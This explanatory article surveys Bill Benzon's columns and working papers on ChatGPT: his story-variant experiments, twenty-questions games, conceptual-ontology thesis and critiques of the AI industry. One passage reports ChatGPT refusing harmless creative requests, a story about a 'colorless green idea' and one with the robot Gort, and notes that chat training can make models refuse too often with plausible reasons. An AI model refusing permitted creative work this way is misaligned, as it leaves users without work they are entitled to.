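# Bill Benzon's 3 Quarks Daily columns on ChatGPT and artificial intelligence

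## Who is Bill Benzon, and what has he written about AI for 3 Quarks Daily?

William (Bill) Benzon is an American literary scholar who writes about language, the mind, music and computing. He trained as a critic of poetry, learned in the 1970s to build computer models of word meaning, and has worked for most of his career as an independent scholar. He keeps a blog, New Savanna, and writes a column for 3 Quarks Daily, a web magazine that links to articles elsewhere during the week and publishes its columnists' original essays on Mondays. He began writing often about artificial intelligence (AI) in the column after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

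In his introduction on the discussion forum LessWrong, Benzon says he has written academic articles and two trade books: *Visualization: The Second Computer Revolution* (1989), with Richard Friedhoff, and *Beethoven's Anvil: Music in Mind and Culture* (2001). He adds that he has written a good deal that never went through a conventional publisher. He calls these documents working papers and posts them online himself.

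### A poem as a standard for theories of mind

In his column of 27 March 2023, *From “Kubla Khan” through GPT and beyond*, Benzon (2023) describes how he came to AI. In the spring of 1969, his last semester as an undergraduate at Johns Hopkins University, he became hooked on Samuel Taylor Coleridge's poem "Kubla Khan." One of his teachers there, the literary scholar Richard Macksey, had helped to organize a 1966 conference that brought French structuralism, the search for formal patterns beneath texts and customs, to American critics. Benzon stayed at Hopkins for a master's degree and wrote his thesis on the poem.

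"Kubla Khan" has 54 lines in two parts. The first 36 describe the Khan's pleasure dome and the river and chasm around it. In the remaining 18, a poet wishes he could rebuild the dome in song. The "caves of ice" that close the first part reappear inside the second. Benzon found that each part has a nested structure, in which the middle section has a middle of its own. *Xanadu, GPT, and Beyond* (New Savanna, 2023) compares this structure to a matryoshka doll. Computer programs are often nested in the same way, with one routine calling another and resuming when the inner one has finished. Benzon took the nesting as a hint that something like a computation lay behind the poem. The inference is loose, because a poet can arrive at a nested pattern by ear, by plan or by revision, and the pattern alone does not show which.

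Benzon could not follow up the hint with literary criticism, so he turned to computing. As a doctoral student in English at the State University of New York at Buffalo, he joined the research group of David Hays, a computational linguist who had earlier worked on machine translation. There he used a semantic network, a diagram of concepts and the relations between them, to analyze a Shakespeare sonnet. The sinologist Victor Mair, who introduced the column to linguists in Language Log's *Hallucinations*, says Benzon went on to neuroscience, comparative and developmental psychology, the evolution of culture, and finally GPT, OpenAI's family of language models.

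By 1972 "Kubla Khan" had become the standard against which Benzon measured his understanding of the human mind. By this standard, a theory of mind has to explain how a person could write such a poem and how a reader could follow it. He applied the same standard to machines in a follow-up post, *Inching “Kubla Khan” and GPT into the same intellectual framework*. Researchers were then publishing dozens of papers on AI systems' test scores, which Benzon thought had some value, but not as measures of human thought. He wrote, "Show me a device that is adequate to 'Kubla Khan'," and said there would then be something to discuss.

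He conceded in the same post that what "adequate" means, and how anyone would demonstrate it, are serious open issues. The poem is therefore a guide to what Benzon finds missing in a theory, but a poor test, since no result would count as a pass or a fail. Alan Wachtel, a Language Log reader, tried something simpler. He asked ChatGPT several times to continue the poem in Coleridge's style and got apt phrases surrounded by cliché. He thought much better of a continuation that the writer Stephen Marche had produced with Sudowrite, a program based on the older GPT-3, and could almost believe it was Coleridge's. Even a perfect pastiche would not answer Benzon's question about the process behind the poem.

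In a covering note to Mair, Benzon described the column as an implicit critique of the language model business. He wrote that the very clever people building engines that pour out language showed little interest in language or the sciences that study it. He also called the machines "marvelous and fascinating." One commenter answered with a line credited to Fred Jelinek, who led speech recognition research at IBM: every time he fired a linguist, accuracy went up.

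### Language models, symbolic AI and conceptual ontologies

Jelinek's joke depends on the difference between two ways of building a machine that handles language. Benzon learned the older one, symbolic AI, in which researchers write down rules and networks of concepts by hand. A semantic network might contain nodes for "dog" and "animal" and a link between them labeled "is a kind of." If another link records that animals breathe, a program can follow the two links and conclude that dogs breathe. Anyone can read what such a system contains, but researchers have to enter every piece of it.

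A large language model (LLM), the kind of system that drives ChatGPT, starts with no such entries. It is a neural network, which is to say a very large set of adjustable numbers, or weights, that turn an input into an output. The input is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The output is a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

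During training, a program shows the network a stretch of real text, compares the network's probabilities with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make that token a little more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the string, and computes the probabilities again. After this initial training, developers train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. They don't enter facts such as "a dog is an animal" by hand. Whatever corresponds to that fact is spread across the weights and can't simply be looked up.

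Benzon calls this situation the digital wilderness, and he gives the phrase two meanings in a 2025 introduction he posted on New Savanna. First, when ChatGPT appeared, its behavior was mostly unexplored, even by the people who had prepared it for release. Second, the mechanism that produces the behavior was obscure, and would remain so however many conversations people had with the chatbot.

Benzon hopes to find a conceptual ontology in the wilderness. He takes the word "ontology" from computer science, where it means the system of categories that determines what kinds of things there are in a domain and what can be said of them. Philosophers use it for the study of what exists. Saying that a rock is asleep is odd in a different way from wrongly saying that a dog is asleep, because rocks are not the kind of thing that sleeps or wakes.

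His example is salt and sodium chloride. Salt is a white, grainy substance that people know by its look and taste. Sodium chloride is a compound of two elements, and the term makes sense only to someone who has ideas about elements and how they combine. Both terms refer to nearly the same stuff, but cooks used salt for thousands of years before any chemist had the concept of sodium chloride. The two concepts belong to different systems, one that includes pinches and another that includes molecular weights.

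Symbolic AI researchers had to write out their ontologies. Benzon holds that LLMs must contain ontologies too, latent in their weights, because the text they generate is consistent with ontological distinctions. He wants researchers to build software that would find these ontologies and make them explicit, which would reconnect LLMs with the symbolic AI he learned in Buffalo. So far he has based his argument on what ChatGPT writes, and much of his work since 2022 has been collecting that evidence.

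### The columns

The series had a forerunner in 2020, when 3 Quarks Daily published Benzon's interview with Hollis Robbins, a scholar of the African American sonnet. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released that year, also had a part in the interview. ChatGPT, released to the public two and a half years after GPT-3, was free and far easier to use, and Benzon took to it at once. On 5 December 2022 he told the Humanist mailing list that he had already filled 30 pages with transcripts. His message, in *algorithms and AI*, a digest of posts by Lachance and Benzon (2022), sets out an attitude that runs through the later columns. While many users were trying to trip the chatbot up, he preferred to cooperate with it and spoke of "piloting" it toward a goal. He also criticized both those who expected the superintelligent machines of the movies and those who dismissed the technology as mere statistics. He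 thought both groups were treating something new as if it were already familiar.

Benzon's own posts and messages date the following columns on AI:

- 5 December 2022, *Conversing with ChatGPT about Jaws, Mimetic Desire, and Sacrifice*. Benzon guides ChatGPT through a reading of Steven Spielberg's film in the terms of René Girard, who held that people copy one another's desires and resolve the resulting conflicts by turning on a victim.
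- 27 March 2023, *From "Kubla Khan" through GPT and beyond*. The intellectual autobiography described above.
- March 2024, *Thirteen Ways to Think About an A.I.* The title plays on Wallace Stevens's poem about a blackbird. According to New Savanna's *Thirteen Ways to Think about an A.I. @3QD* (2024), the piece came easily after Benzon had given up on another subject.
- 23 June 2025, *Trapped in Work Mode*. Benzon asks what people will do with themselves if AI takes their jobs, and places the main difficulty in ideas, myths and institutions rather than in the technology.
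- 23 February 2026, *Chess and Language as Paradigmatic Cases for Artificial Intelligence*. AI researchers studied chess from the beginning and came to natural language only in the 1970s, Benzon recalls in New Savanna's *Chess, Language, and AI @3QD* (2026); until then language belonged to computational linguists, whose first problem was machine translation.
- March 2026, *The Paradox of Contemporary AI: Engineering Success and Institutional Failure*. In a May post on New Savanna (2026) Benzon offered this title as a statement of his attitude, and called public anxiety about AI one reflection of the failure.

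Another column in the series compares investment in AI to a share in a whaling voyage. Two others argue against predictions of AI doom, Benzon's label for the belief that a superintelligent AI will probably exterminate humanity.

The column is roughly monthly. Benzon called it "once-a-month" in March 2024, though he had briefly considered skipping that month, and he published in February, March and April of 2026. He covers AI less regularly. In March 2024 he gave up on writing about his plan for a story set in Kisangani, in the Congo Basin, in the future world of Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *New York 2140*. The April 2026 column, as he describes it on New Savanna (2026), reported mystical experiences, including a moment of dissolving light and bliss while he was playing in his college rock band.

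Unlike the other AI columns, *Trapped in Work Mode* hardly concerns the technology. New Savanna's *Trapped in work-mode @3QD* (2025) outlines the argument. Benzon's father, a talented man with many interests, spent an enormous amount of his retirement playing solitaire, and professional coaches now help people adjust to retirement. Benzon concludes from this that industrial society has trained people so thoroughly for work that many cannot use free time. He suggests that a universal basic income for workers displaced by AI would therefore indirectly subsidize the drug industry. The examples show that some retirees struggle to fill their days, but they are weak evidence for a prediction about younger people on a basic income, who would also differ from retirees in health and might still look for work.

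### Column, blog and working paper

The column on work ends without a remedy, but on his blog the same day Benzon proposed a society organized around *Homo ludens*, the playing human, a term from the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga's 1938 book of that name. In support, he quoted a long passage in which Huizinga blames the nineteenth century for making work an idol. He also reproduced a reader's comment that human flourishing also depends on other forms of life.

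Benzon often uses his blog, New Savanna, to record experiments and try out ideas, his working papers to gather the material and analyze it at length, and his columns to present the argument to general readers. He estimates that a large fraction of his intellectual output appears on the blog in some form. In May 2026 the blog was 16 years old and had 911 subject tags, which he treats as a very crude count of new ideas.

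The "Kubla Khan" column shows how Benzon moves material between the three. On the day it appeared, he also posted *What does GPT-4 have to say about Coleridge, “Kubla Khan,” and related matters?* (2023) on New Savanna. The post contains the transcript of a session in which he questioned GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, about Coleridge, the poem and its later presence in popular culture. Five months later he retold the column's story in a working paper. By 28 February 2026, five days after the chess column came out, it was a chapter in a working paper that Benzon announced on New Savanna (2026). The paper contrasts chess, which has fixed rules and a bounded board, with language, which has open-ended rules and depends on bodily experience. A post on LessWrong followed on 5 March.

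The division is not strict, since the *Jaws* column itself presented the experiment and the blog got only a short coda. The papers are still the best source for Benzon's evidence, and *ChatGPT: Exploring the Digital Wilderness, Findings and Prospects*, a working paper of January 2025, is the guide to them. It summarizes his work with ChatGPT up to that point and reprints the abstracts and contents of 11 working papers about the chatbot and seven background documents on the mind and brain. Benzon posted it on Academia.edu, SSRN and ResearchGate. He warns that complete transcripts fill much, perhaps most, of the 11 papers. The transcripts make the papers slow to read but let readers check his interpretation against ChatGPT's words.

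The guide's abstract should be read with some care because Benzon edited it from two summaries of the paper's body written by Claude 3.5, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It uses the phrases "systematic investigation" and "carefully constructed prompts." In the introduction, Benzon's own account on New Savanna is more relaxed. He calls his methods qualitative or naturalistic, closer to literary criticism or to Claude Lévi-Strauss's analysis of myths than to conventional cognitive science, and says he starts without a list of behaviors to look for. He has most often asked simply for a story.

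He also acknowledges there that the versions of ChatGPT he used are no longer available on the web. As far as he can tell, none of his results depend on quirks of those versions. Nobody can now repeat the original sessions to check this, though anyone can try the same prompts on a newer model.

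## What did Benzon find when he tested ChatGPT?

Benzon published his first test of ChatGPT in his *Jaws* column of 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released the chatbot. He wanted to know whether it could interpret Spielberg's film using René Girard's ideas of mimetic, or copied, desire and the sacrifice of a victim. He asked ChatGPT about the film, then about Girard, and then whether and how Girard's ideas applied to the film. ChatGPT was able to apply them, which Benzon regards as reasoning by analogy because it requires matching people and events in a film to the roles in a theory.

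Benzon had by then done a good deal of the work himself, choosing the film and the theory and laying out both in the conversation before asking ChatGPT to match them. Five weeks later he tried without that preparation. In his blog post *Second Time Around* (2023), he put the whole task into one prompt and had ChatGPT answer it four times. The first answer explained Girard adequately and called the shark a scapegoat, but never applied mimetic desire to the film. In the second, which Benzon thought much better, bathers wanted to swim because others were swimming. The third answer turned the three shark hunters into rivals, and the fourth united them in a desire to kill the shark.

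Benzon commented on how the answers were organized and how they differed, but did not check them against the film. ChatGPT could fill the roles in Girard's scheme, but sometimes it changed the film to do so. In the third answer, the police chief Brody and the scientist Hooper at first resist the idea of a killer shark, but in the film they insist on it, against the mayor. The same answer has Quint, the professional hunter, sacrifice himself to save the others, but in the film the shark eats him as his boat sinks. The scapegoat reading is also shaky, because Girard's victims are innocent of the harm that the crowd blames on them, and this shark really has been killing people.

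Benzon also plays what he calls the Macksey game, named after his teacher at Johns Hopkins, in which ChatGPT has to link very different topics. The game is hard to score because a fluent writer can connect almost any two subjects, and someone has to judge whether the connection is any good.

### Replacing Princess Aurora

Benzon had more control when he worked with stories. He took his method from Lévi-Strauss, who analyzed hundreds of myths by comparing each with a closely related one and noting the differences. Lévi-Strauss had to use the variants he found, but Benzon could ask ChatGPT for new ones. His March 2023 working paper, *ChatGPT tells stories, and a note about reverse engineering*, contains 12 such experiments.

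Benzon asked ChatGPT for a story about a hero and used the result as the source story for his experiments. In it, a dragon terrorizes the kingdom of Princess Aurora, who has a beautiful singing voice. The knights can't defeat the dragon, so she sings to it until it is calm. In each experiment, Benzon pasted a story into the prompt, named a new hero or villain, and asked for a new version. He then compared the two versions, looking for changes he had not specified.

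| Replacement for Aurora | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|
| Henry the Eloquent | Had Henry calm the dragon by talking to it |
| William the Lazy | Sent knights to deal with the dragon while William gave guidance from his castle |
| XP-708-DQ | Took the name for a robot's and moved the story into science fiction |
| A giant chocolate milkshake | Replaced the dragon with a heatwave, and the knights with ice cream and cakes |
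| A colorless green idea | Refused to write the story |

ChatGPT made XP-708-DQ a robot and gave the milkshake a kingdom of desserts, though Benzon had specified neither. He concluded that how much the story changes depends roughly on how different the new character is from the old one. Replacing a princess with a prince takes small adjustments, but replacing her with a milkshake requires a different kind of kingdom. Benzon takes this as evidence that the model contains a conceptual ontology.

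Benzon worded his prompts differently, which complicates the comparison. For William, he asked for the same story with whatever other changes seemed necessary. In one of the two robot experiments, he asked only for "a similar story," which invites a bigger change whoever the hero is. A stricter experiment would keep the wording fixed, run each replacement many times, and have someone rate how different the characters are before seeing the stories.

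A year later Benzon got the same effect with new characters. *Pattern, Conceptual Ontology, and the Well-Turned Story [ChatGPT]* (2024) starts from a tale about Elara, a village girl who touches a glowing orb in the forest and gains the power to talk to the creatures there. A wise elder sends her on a quest to save the village. Benzon then asked for a version about "Z78-ß∆-9.06Q", in which the elder became a city's central processor, and another in which Elara is a candied kumquat and the elder became a Candy Queen. All three stories have nine paragraphs (Benzon counted seven), and the paragraphs match one for one. Benzon describes this as a single structure of slots filled from three different worlds.

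The stories' worlds overlap slightly. Z78 finds a hologram of the enchanted forest "from the previous tale," an odd thing for a character to come across. Several matching paragraphs also open with the same words in all three versions, so ChatGPT was closely following the text in front of it.

### Colorless green ideas and a robot in a fairy tale

ChatGPT refused the colorless green idea on 17 January 2023, explaining that the phrase was an example of language that is grammatical but meaningless. The linguist Noam Chomsky made up the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to argue that grammar is independent of meaning. Benzon took the refusal as a sign that ChatGPT respects the boundaries between categories, since ideas are not the kind of thing that can have a color.

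He ran into another such boundary in February. In *Exploring Lily’s world with ChatGPT [things an AI won’t do]*, he began with a fairy tale about a girl named Lily and a magical fish, and used 17 more prompts to fill in her village, her friends and a rebellion. Tired of the constant cheerfulness, he asked what happened when a flying saucer landed and a robot named Gort got out. ChatGPT recognized Gort from the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* and declined because Lily's story had not included science fiction. Benzon wrote that ChatGPT has some sense of "Realms of Being," although it can't tell which of them are real.

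ChatGPT did not keep to either boundary for long. Benzon records in *Stories by ChatGPT* (2023) that on 12 February it agreed to write about colorless green ideas and even produced a realistic story on the subject, about Chomsky's work. By the time it rejected Gort, it had already pitted William the Lazy against calypso-dancing space aliens. In a later comic serial, it put Gort in a bar with the Green Knight, Groucho Marx and Charlie Brown.

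A simpler explanation of the first refusal is that Chomsky's sentence is famous. ChatGPT gave the textbook account of the phrase, which it could have learned as a fact about linguistics without detecting any clash between ideas and colors. Testing an obscure phrase with the same fault, such as "a transparent purple theorem," would help separate the two explanations.

Chat training may account for some of the rest. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse certain requests. When Benzon asked for stories about a criminal named Jack, it wrote about embezzling, robbery and drug dealing, but refused to write about rape or shooting. A model trained this way can refuse too often and give a plausible reason for refusing. OpenAI also updated the chatbot several times that winter, so Benzon may have been testing different versions in January and February.

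### Twenty questions

In October 2023 Benzon used the game of twenty questions to examine the categories in another way. One player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A good questioner starts with broad categories and narrows them down, so the game depends on knowing how categories fit inside one another. Benzon played 12 games, two for each of three concrete targets (bicycle, squid and apple) and three abstract ones (justice, evolution and truth). *ChatGPT Plays 20 Questions [sometimes needs help]* has the transcripts of the first six, which he played against the version of ChatGPT dated 25 September.

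ChatGPT found "justice" in 7 questions and "evolution" in 8, both without hints. "Truth" took 19 questions and 7 hints, the most hints of any round. "Apple" took 31 questions and 5 hints, and "bicycle" and "squid" each took more than 20 questions, also with hints. The results surprised Benzon, who had vaguely expected "justice" to take a while. After the second round, he still thought ChatGPT did better with abstract targets on the whole.

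Benzon warned against reading statistical significance into the first six games, and asked what population of words a larger test should sample. His transcripts give other grounds for caution. He made mistakes when answering ChatGPT's questions, and once failed to confirm that a squid is a living organism. He also judged the abstract games more generously. He declared one game won when ChatGPT asked whether the concept was related to the idea of justice, but when it asked in another whether the object was related to a bicycle or cycling, he said yes and let it go on for two more questions.

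The choice of targets might explain the gap, though two questions do not. Justice is one of the first examples anyone would give of an ethical idea, while a squid is one of thousands of animals. Something like usury would be a fairer comparison with the squid.

Gary Smith, an emeritus economist at Pomona College, attacked Benzon's interpretation of the apple game in *LLMs Are Still Faux Intelligence* (Mind Matters, 2023). After learning that the fruit was red, ChatGPT had guessed strawberry, cherry, raspberry, pomegranate and blueberry, repeated itself, and reached apple only when Benzon had nearly described one. Smith took this to confirm that ChatGPT does not know what words mean, and rejected Benzon's view that it "can do some kinds of reasoning." He added that ChatGPT had never really named "evolution" either.

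Smith is right that the game was bad. But when Benzon played "apple" again, ChatGPT needed only 11 questions, and a single game, good or bad, isn't enough to judge the system. Smith's wider claim that LLMs are incapable of logical reasoning has not held up, because later models solve far harder problems than the altered card puzzle he proposed as a test.

Independent research supports Benzon's basic point that ChatGPT's writing reflects a set of categories. In *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, Köhler and Neuhaus (2024) systematically studied ChatGPT 3.5's answers and found implicit ontological categories in them, although the model has no explicit ontology. The word "mercurial" also fits ChatGPT's treatment of the colorless green idea, which it ruled out in January and accepted in February.

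### Three levels of a story

Benzon used the Aurora experiments to conjecture about how the model works internally. He describes a story on three levels: the whole trajectory, the segments within it, and the sentences within each segment. His hero stories have five segments, which he calls Donné (French for "given," the opening situation), Disturb, Plan, Enact and Celebrate. The dragon's arrival belongs to Disturb and Aurora's singing to Enact. English grammar would allow the kingdom to celebrate before the dragon arrives, so something above the sentence level has to keep the events in order.

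Benzon's conjecture is that an LLM's next-token probabilities follow the three levels, nested one inside another, and that the model's weights encode the nesting. He put this in words and left a quantitative model as an open question, but a formula makes the claim easier to examine. Let *g* be the kind of story under way and *s* the current segment:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(*g* | text so far) × P(*s* | *g*, text so far) × P(next token | *g*, *s*, text so far)

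The sum runs over every kind of story and every segment. Anyone can split up any distribution over text this way on paper, so the conjecture has content only if the network computes something that corresponds to *g* and *s* and uses it to choose the next word.

Benzon asked ChatGPT dozens of times to "Tell me a story" and reported that he kept getting Jack, a beanstalk and a giant. In more than 100 stories, he had not seen a sad ending unless he asked for one. He thought this required something like a plan, and that the plan was in the weights. He objected to the standard account, for which he quoted the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, that an LLM produces its tokens without a "global plan." Language Log's readers argued over the idea in March 2023, under the post *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk*.

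A commenter called DJL answered that templates and scripts on top of the language model could explain the regularity. Benzon asked where the scripts came from, and why the chatbot would need a language model if the chatbot wrote the stories by itself. Benzon was closer to how ChatGPT works, since chat training adjusts the weights of the same network that produces every token. DJL still had a point, because chat training changes what the network writes, so a pattern in ChatGPT's stories need not come from the stories used in its initial training.

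The Aurora experiments can't show whether the five segments came from the model's weights or from the prompt, because Benzon put a complete story into each prompt. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next again. Benzon suggested that this mechanism could produce his retellings by copying the pattern with one element changed. In that case, the five segments could have come from the prompt, and the weights would need to hold only a general ability to copy.

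### Twenty stories from one word

One of Benzon's experiments avoids this difficulty because it had no source story. On 13 October 2023 he gave ChatGPT the word "story" 20 times. He collected ten stories in one session and started a new session for each of the other ten. In 19 of the 20, someone in a fairy-tale world goes out exploring and comes home with something that benefits the community. The exception was about a girl named Lily who makes chalk drawings around a city with an artist.

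Benzon expected more variety among the ten stories from a single session than among the ten from separate sessions, because ChatGPT takes the earlier part of a conversation into account. The heroine was called Elara in two of the single-session stories and five of the others. He called this assessment quick and dirty. Even if the two conditions did not differ, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time.

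The 19 similar stories are stronger evidence. Benzon's prompt contained no template that could have supplied the pattern, so it came from the model or from OpenAI's hidden instructions to it. Benzon inferred that the pattern was ChatGPT's prototype of a story, abstracted from all the stories in its training text, though he assumed that fine-tuning had some effect. The earlier beanstalk stories suggest that the effect was large. In February and March ChatGPT wrote about Jack stealing from giants, but by October it was writing about Elara exploring enchanted forests. The world's stories had hardly changed in those eight months, but OpenAI had kept revising the chatbot.

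### Looking inside a model

Benzon wrote in 2023 that his work on transcripts and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute, were both necessary. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which bears directly on Benzon's dispute with Wolfram. They traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it." Features inside the model that stand for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit," were active before it wrote any of the second line, and it ended that line with "rabbit."

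The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit." When they added a feature for "green," it wrote one that ended in "green." The internal target was therefore shaping the words that led up to it. This supports Benzon's general claim that a model can choose one token at a time and still be working toward something later in the text. But the plan covered only a single line of verse, which is much shorter than a story in five segments.

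Zhichen Dong and colleagues studied something closer to storytelling in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025). They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal state of several models after each had processed a prompt but before it had generated any text. The probes could predict properties of the answer, including its length and the choice of character in a story. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not be using it.

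Jatin Nainani and colleagues, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), found that Google's small model Gemma-2-2B improvised on the rhyming task rather than planning ahead. On programming tasks it planned some of the time, and training it to follow instructions refined plans that the base model could already make. This supports Benzon's view over DJL's on where plans come from, at least in one small model. To test the three levels, researchers could look for a feature that is active while the dragon is still a threat, suppress it, and see whether the story skips ahead to the celebration.

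## What do language models and their makers fail to understand, according to Benzon?

A model that plans a line of verse around the rhyme word "rabbit" may still not understand what a rabbit is. Benzon holds that an LLM trained only on text learns how words relate to one another but not how they relate to the world. He also holds that the people who build LLMs know a great deal about computing but too little about language and the mind. Either claim could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

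### Why text can teach a model so much

Benzon's April 2023 column, *World, Mind, Learnability, Large Language Models, and the Metaphysical Structure of the Cosmos*, starts with *Powers of Ten*, a nine-minute 1977 film that zooms out from a picnic in Chicago to distant galaxies, then back in to the particles inside an atom. After a digression on Disney's *Fantasia*, Benzon asks what the world must be like for anyone to be able to learn its structure.

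A world whose properties combined at random could not be learned. One feathered thing might lay eggs, the next burn like coal and a third dissolve in water, so knowing about one would tell you nothing about the others. In the actual world, properties come in bundles, people form concepts to match the bundles, and their writing follows their concepts. The patterns in a text therefore depend on both the world and the writer's mind, and a network that learns to predict text has to pick up some of each. In *Metaphysics and Large Language Models @ 3 Quarks Daily* (2023), his blog post about the column, Benzon concludes that LLMs "implicate the metaphysical structure of the cosmos." By metaphysical structure he means the concepts through which people grasp the world, or his conceptual ontology on the largest scale.

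The argument explains why text is so informative, but a model still has no sure way to tell what in the text comes from the world and what comes from the writer. For example, books describe dragons guarding gold as consistently as they describe squirrels burying nuts.

While working on the column, Benzon asked GPT-4 to describe *Powers of Ten*, and it gave a confident but wrong answer. It put the whole solar system in view from 10,000 kilometers up, a distance smaller than the width of the Earth. It also treated a billion meters as a billion kilometers, and it reached the edge of the observable universe at 10^10 meters, though the film continues to 10^24. GPT-4 did get the order right, from the Earth to the solar system, the galaxy and the universe, so it seems to have learned the conceptual scheme but got the measurements wrong. That fits Benzon's thesis about what models learn, but it is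 poor evidence that text can't teach the measurements, since any astronomy textbook gives them.

### Colored dots

Six weeks before that column, Benzon had described the limits of text more sharply in a discussion on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He reposted his comments as *The issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)*. He argues that texts contain no meaning, because if they did, anyone could read a foreign language. In his view, a page holds only word forms, and readers who know the code supply the meanings.

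His thought experiment is to replace every word in every text with a colored dot, using one color per word throughout. A transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, could train on strings of dots just as it trains on strings of words. The recoloring leaves every sequence and frequency as it was, so for the same network and training:

P(next dot | dots so far) = P(next word | words so far)

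Someone looking at the model's output would see only dots, but could read it once the words were restored. The experiment is fairly realistic, because software converts every token to a number before the network processes it, so an LLM never processes words in the form people read.

A great deal survives the recoloring. Researchers can represent a word as a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space of many dimensions, and do arithmetic with the positions:

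king − man + woman ≈ queen

The same sum would work for four colors. Benzon was surprised when he first saw it, but only for a second or two. He follows the linguist Sydney Lamb, who treated a word's meaning as a function of its position in a network of relations.

If position in a network is a kind of meaning, though, the dots have some meaning. Benzon addressed this the next day by dividing meaning into parts. Intention is what a speaker does with the words. For example, "John is absent today" is a statement in one intonation and a question in another. Relationality is how words relate to one another, as when oaks and pines are trees and trees can be chopped down. Adhesion links a concept to the world, as taste does for the concept of salt. Abstract concepts adhere through patterns. For example, his teacher Hays defined charity as doing something nice for someone without thought of reward,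 and any story that fits the definition is a case of charity. In Benzon's account, the dots remove adhesion but leave relationality intact, and LLMs do remarkably well on relationality alone.

A commenter called B333 had already objected that writers mention men riding horses far more often than horses riding men, since that is how riding works, and that the dots would preserve this fact about the world. Another reader, replying on LessWrong, proposed a rival thought experiment on the same point. People on another world receive every English book ever written, without pictures, and know nothing of English or of Earth. The reader thought these people could start with page numbers and arithmetic, then learn words such as "prime" from mathematical prose. They might then recognize an inverse-square law in a physics book and work out "planet" and "year." Benzon asked how they would ever identify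 the word for apple, especially if they had no apples.

His question shows that some words would be much harder than others. But if the strangers could recover even "planet," the text must have carried some connection to the world. The same reader pointed out that most people know the Higgs boson only from reading about it. Adhesion seems to be a matter of degree, and text conveys some of it secondhand. Benzon could have made more of the fact that the strangers, unlike a text-only model, have bodies and a world of their own to compare with the books.

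Later work offers some evidence for each side. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) reports that LLMs can recover the meaning of passages in which nonsense replaces the content words. The models had already learned ordinary English, and the passages kept its grammar, so the models' task was far easier than the strangers'. Even so, the result shows how much of a sentence's meaning depends on the relations among its words. Savchuk (2025), in *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue*, describes an experiment in which researchers asked people and a text-only model for the colors of anger, the number three and the made-up word "gricker." The results suggested that direct perception, and not language alone, may be key to reasoning about color.

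Benzon restricted his claim to systems that learn from text alone. He told his critics that multimodal systems, which also take in images or other signals, have access to the physical world. Leading chatbots now accept images, so his 2023 argument no longer applies to them as it stands, though an image of salt still doesn't convey its taste.

Benzon was also less committed to the word "meaning" than his argument suggests. He wrote that he believed the old philosophical arguments against thinking machines, but that ChatGPT's behavior clashed with them: "Damn it! It looks like a duck." He decided to stop using "thinking" as a technical term and suggested that he might have to drop "meaning" too, because neither word helps explain how an LLM works.

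### The captain and the whales

Benzon's complaint about the industry also centers on how LLMs work. In his December 2023 column, *Aye Aye, Cap'n!*, he compares investing in AI to buying shares in a whaling voyage whose captain knows everything about ships and little about whales. The ship is the technology, and the whales are language and thought. A fast ship and a skilled crew may impress an investor, but neither shows that the captain can find a whale. Likewise, success at building larger models does not show that a company understands the intelligence it promises to deliver.

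In the column, Benzon draws on Steven Pinker's reservations about LLMs. Pinker is a Harvard psychologist known for his books on language, and in the analogy he is someone who has studied whales. That year, he publicly complained that ChatGPT had no explicit store of facts about people, places and events, only patterns drawn from text, and could therefore state a falsehood as fluently as a truth. GPT-4's account of *Powers of Ten* is a fair example.

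Real whaling captains, however, learned from earlier voyages, not from zoologists. AI engineers have learned similarly, by training a model, testing it and changing the next one. The analogy has so far been poor investment advice. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, calls Anthropic's stock-market debut the biggest in history. But a high share price depends on profits that investors expect, so the outcome is still uncertain.

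Benzon made this complaint before ChatGPT was released, in *GPT-3 Waterloo or Rubicon Here be Dragons* (2020), a working paper he posted that August, which began as a long comment on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog. He called GPT-3 a significant achievement but feared that its builders would stride over the edge of a cliff and stand proudly in mid-air. He thought researchers in machine translation had done this in the mid-1960s, and those in symbolic AI in the mid-1980s. He found no interest in language or the mind in anything he had read about such models, though he admitted he had read only a small portion of the literature. By 2020 computational linguists were already testing what language models had learned about grammar.

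The paper also contains his first attempt at the missing theory. He pictured the mind as a many-dimensional space of meanings, and a text as a one-dimensional string that someone produces by moving through that space. GPT-3 was trained only on the strings and inferred the paths from them. Since human minds produced the texts, a model of the texts was also a very limited model of the mind. He called GPT-3 a brain in a vat because it lacked the senses and movements through which people acquire common sense. He thought researchers could not get further without understanding what the system was doing.

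### From chess to computation

In *Computation, Chess, and Language in Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026), Benzon traces AI researchers' neglect of language to the field's early focus on chess. He argues that chess suited early AI for two reasons. People regarded it as the pinnacle of human reasoning, so a program that played like a champion seemed likely to open the way to everything else a mind can do. Chess was also easy to put into a computer, because a program can list the legal moves and the replies to each, then score the resulting positions, and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Conversation has no list of legal moves and no rule for deciding whether it has gone well.

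Benzon had meant to argue in his chess column that AI is still under the spell of chess. He didn't get that far, because he could not see how anyone would miss the difference between chess and language. After finishing the column, he decided that computation itself had misled researchers, who had assumed that the first principles of intelligence reduce to those of computing. In his view, intelligence has to meet a stricter requirement, which is to operate with finite resources in an unbounded and geometrically complex world. Having a body commits a creature to those conditions, so he counts embodiment as part of intelligence.

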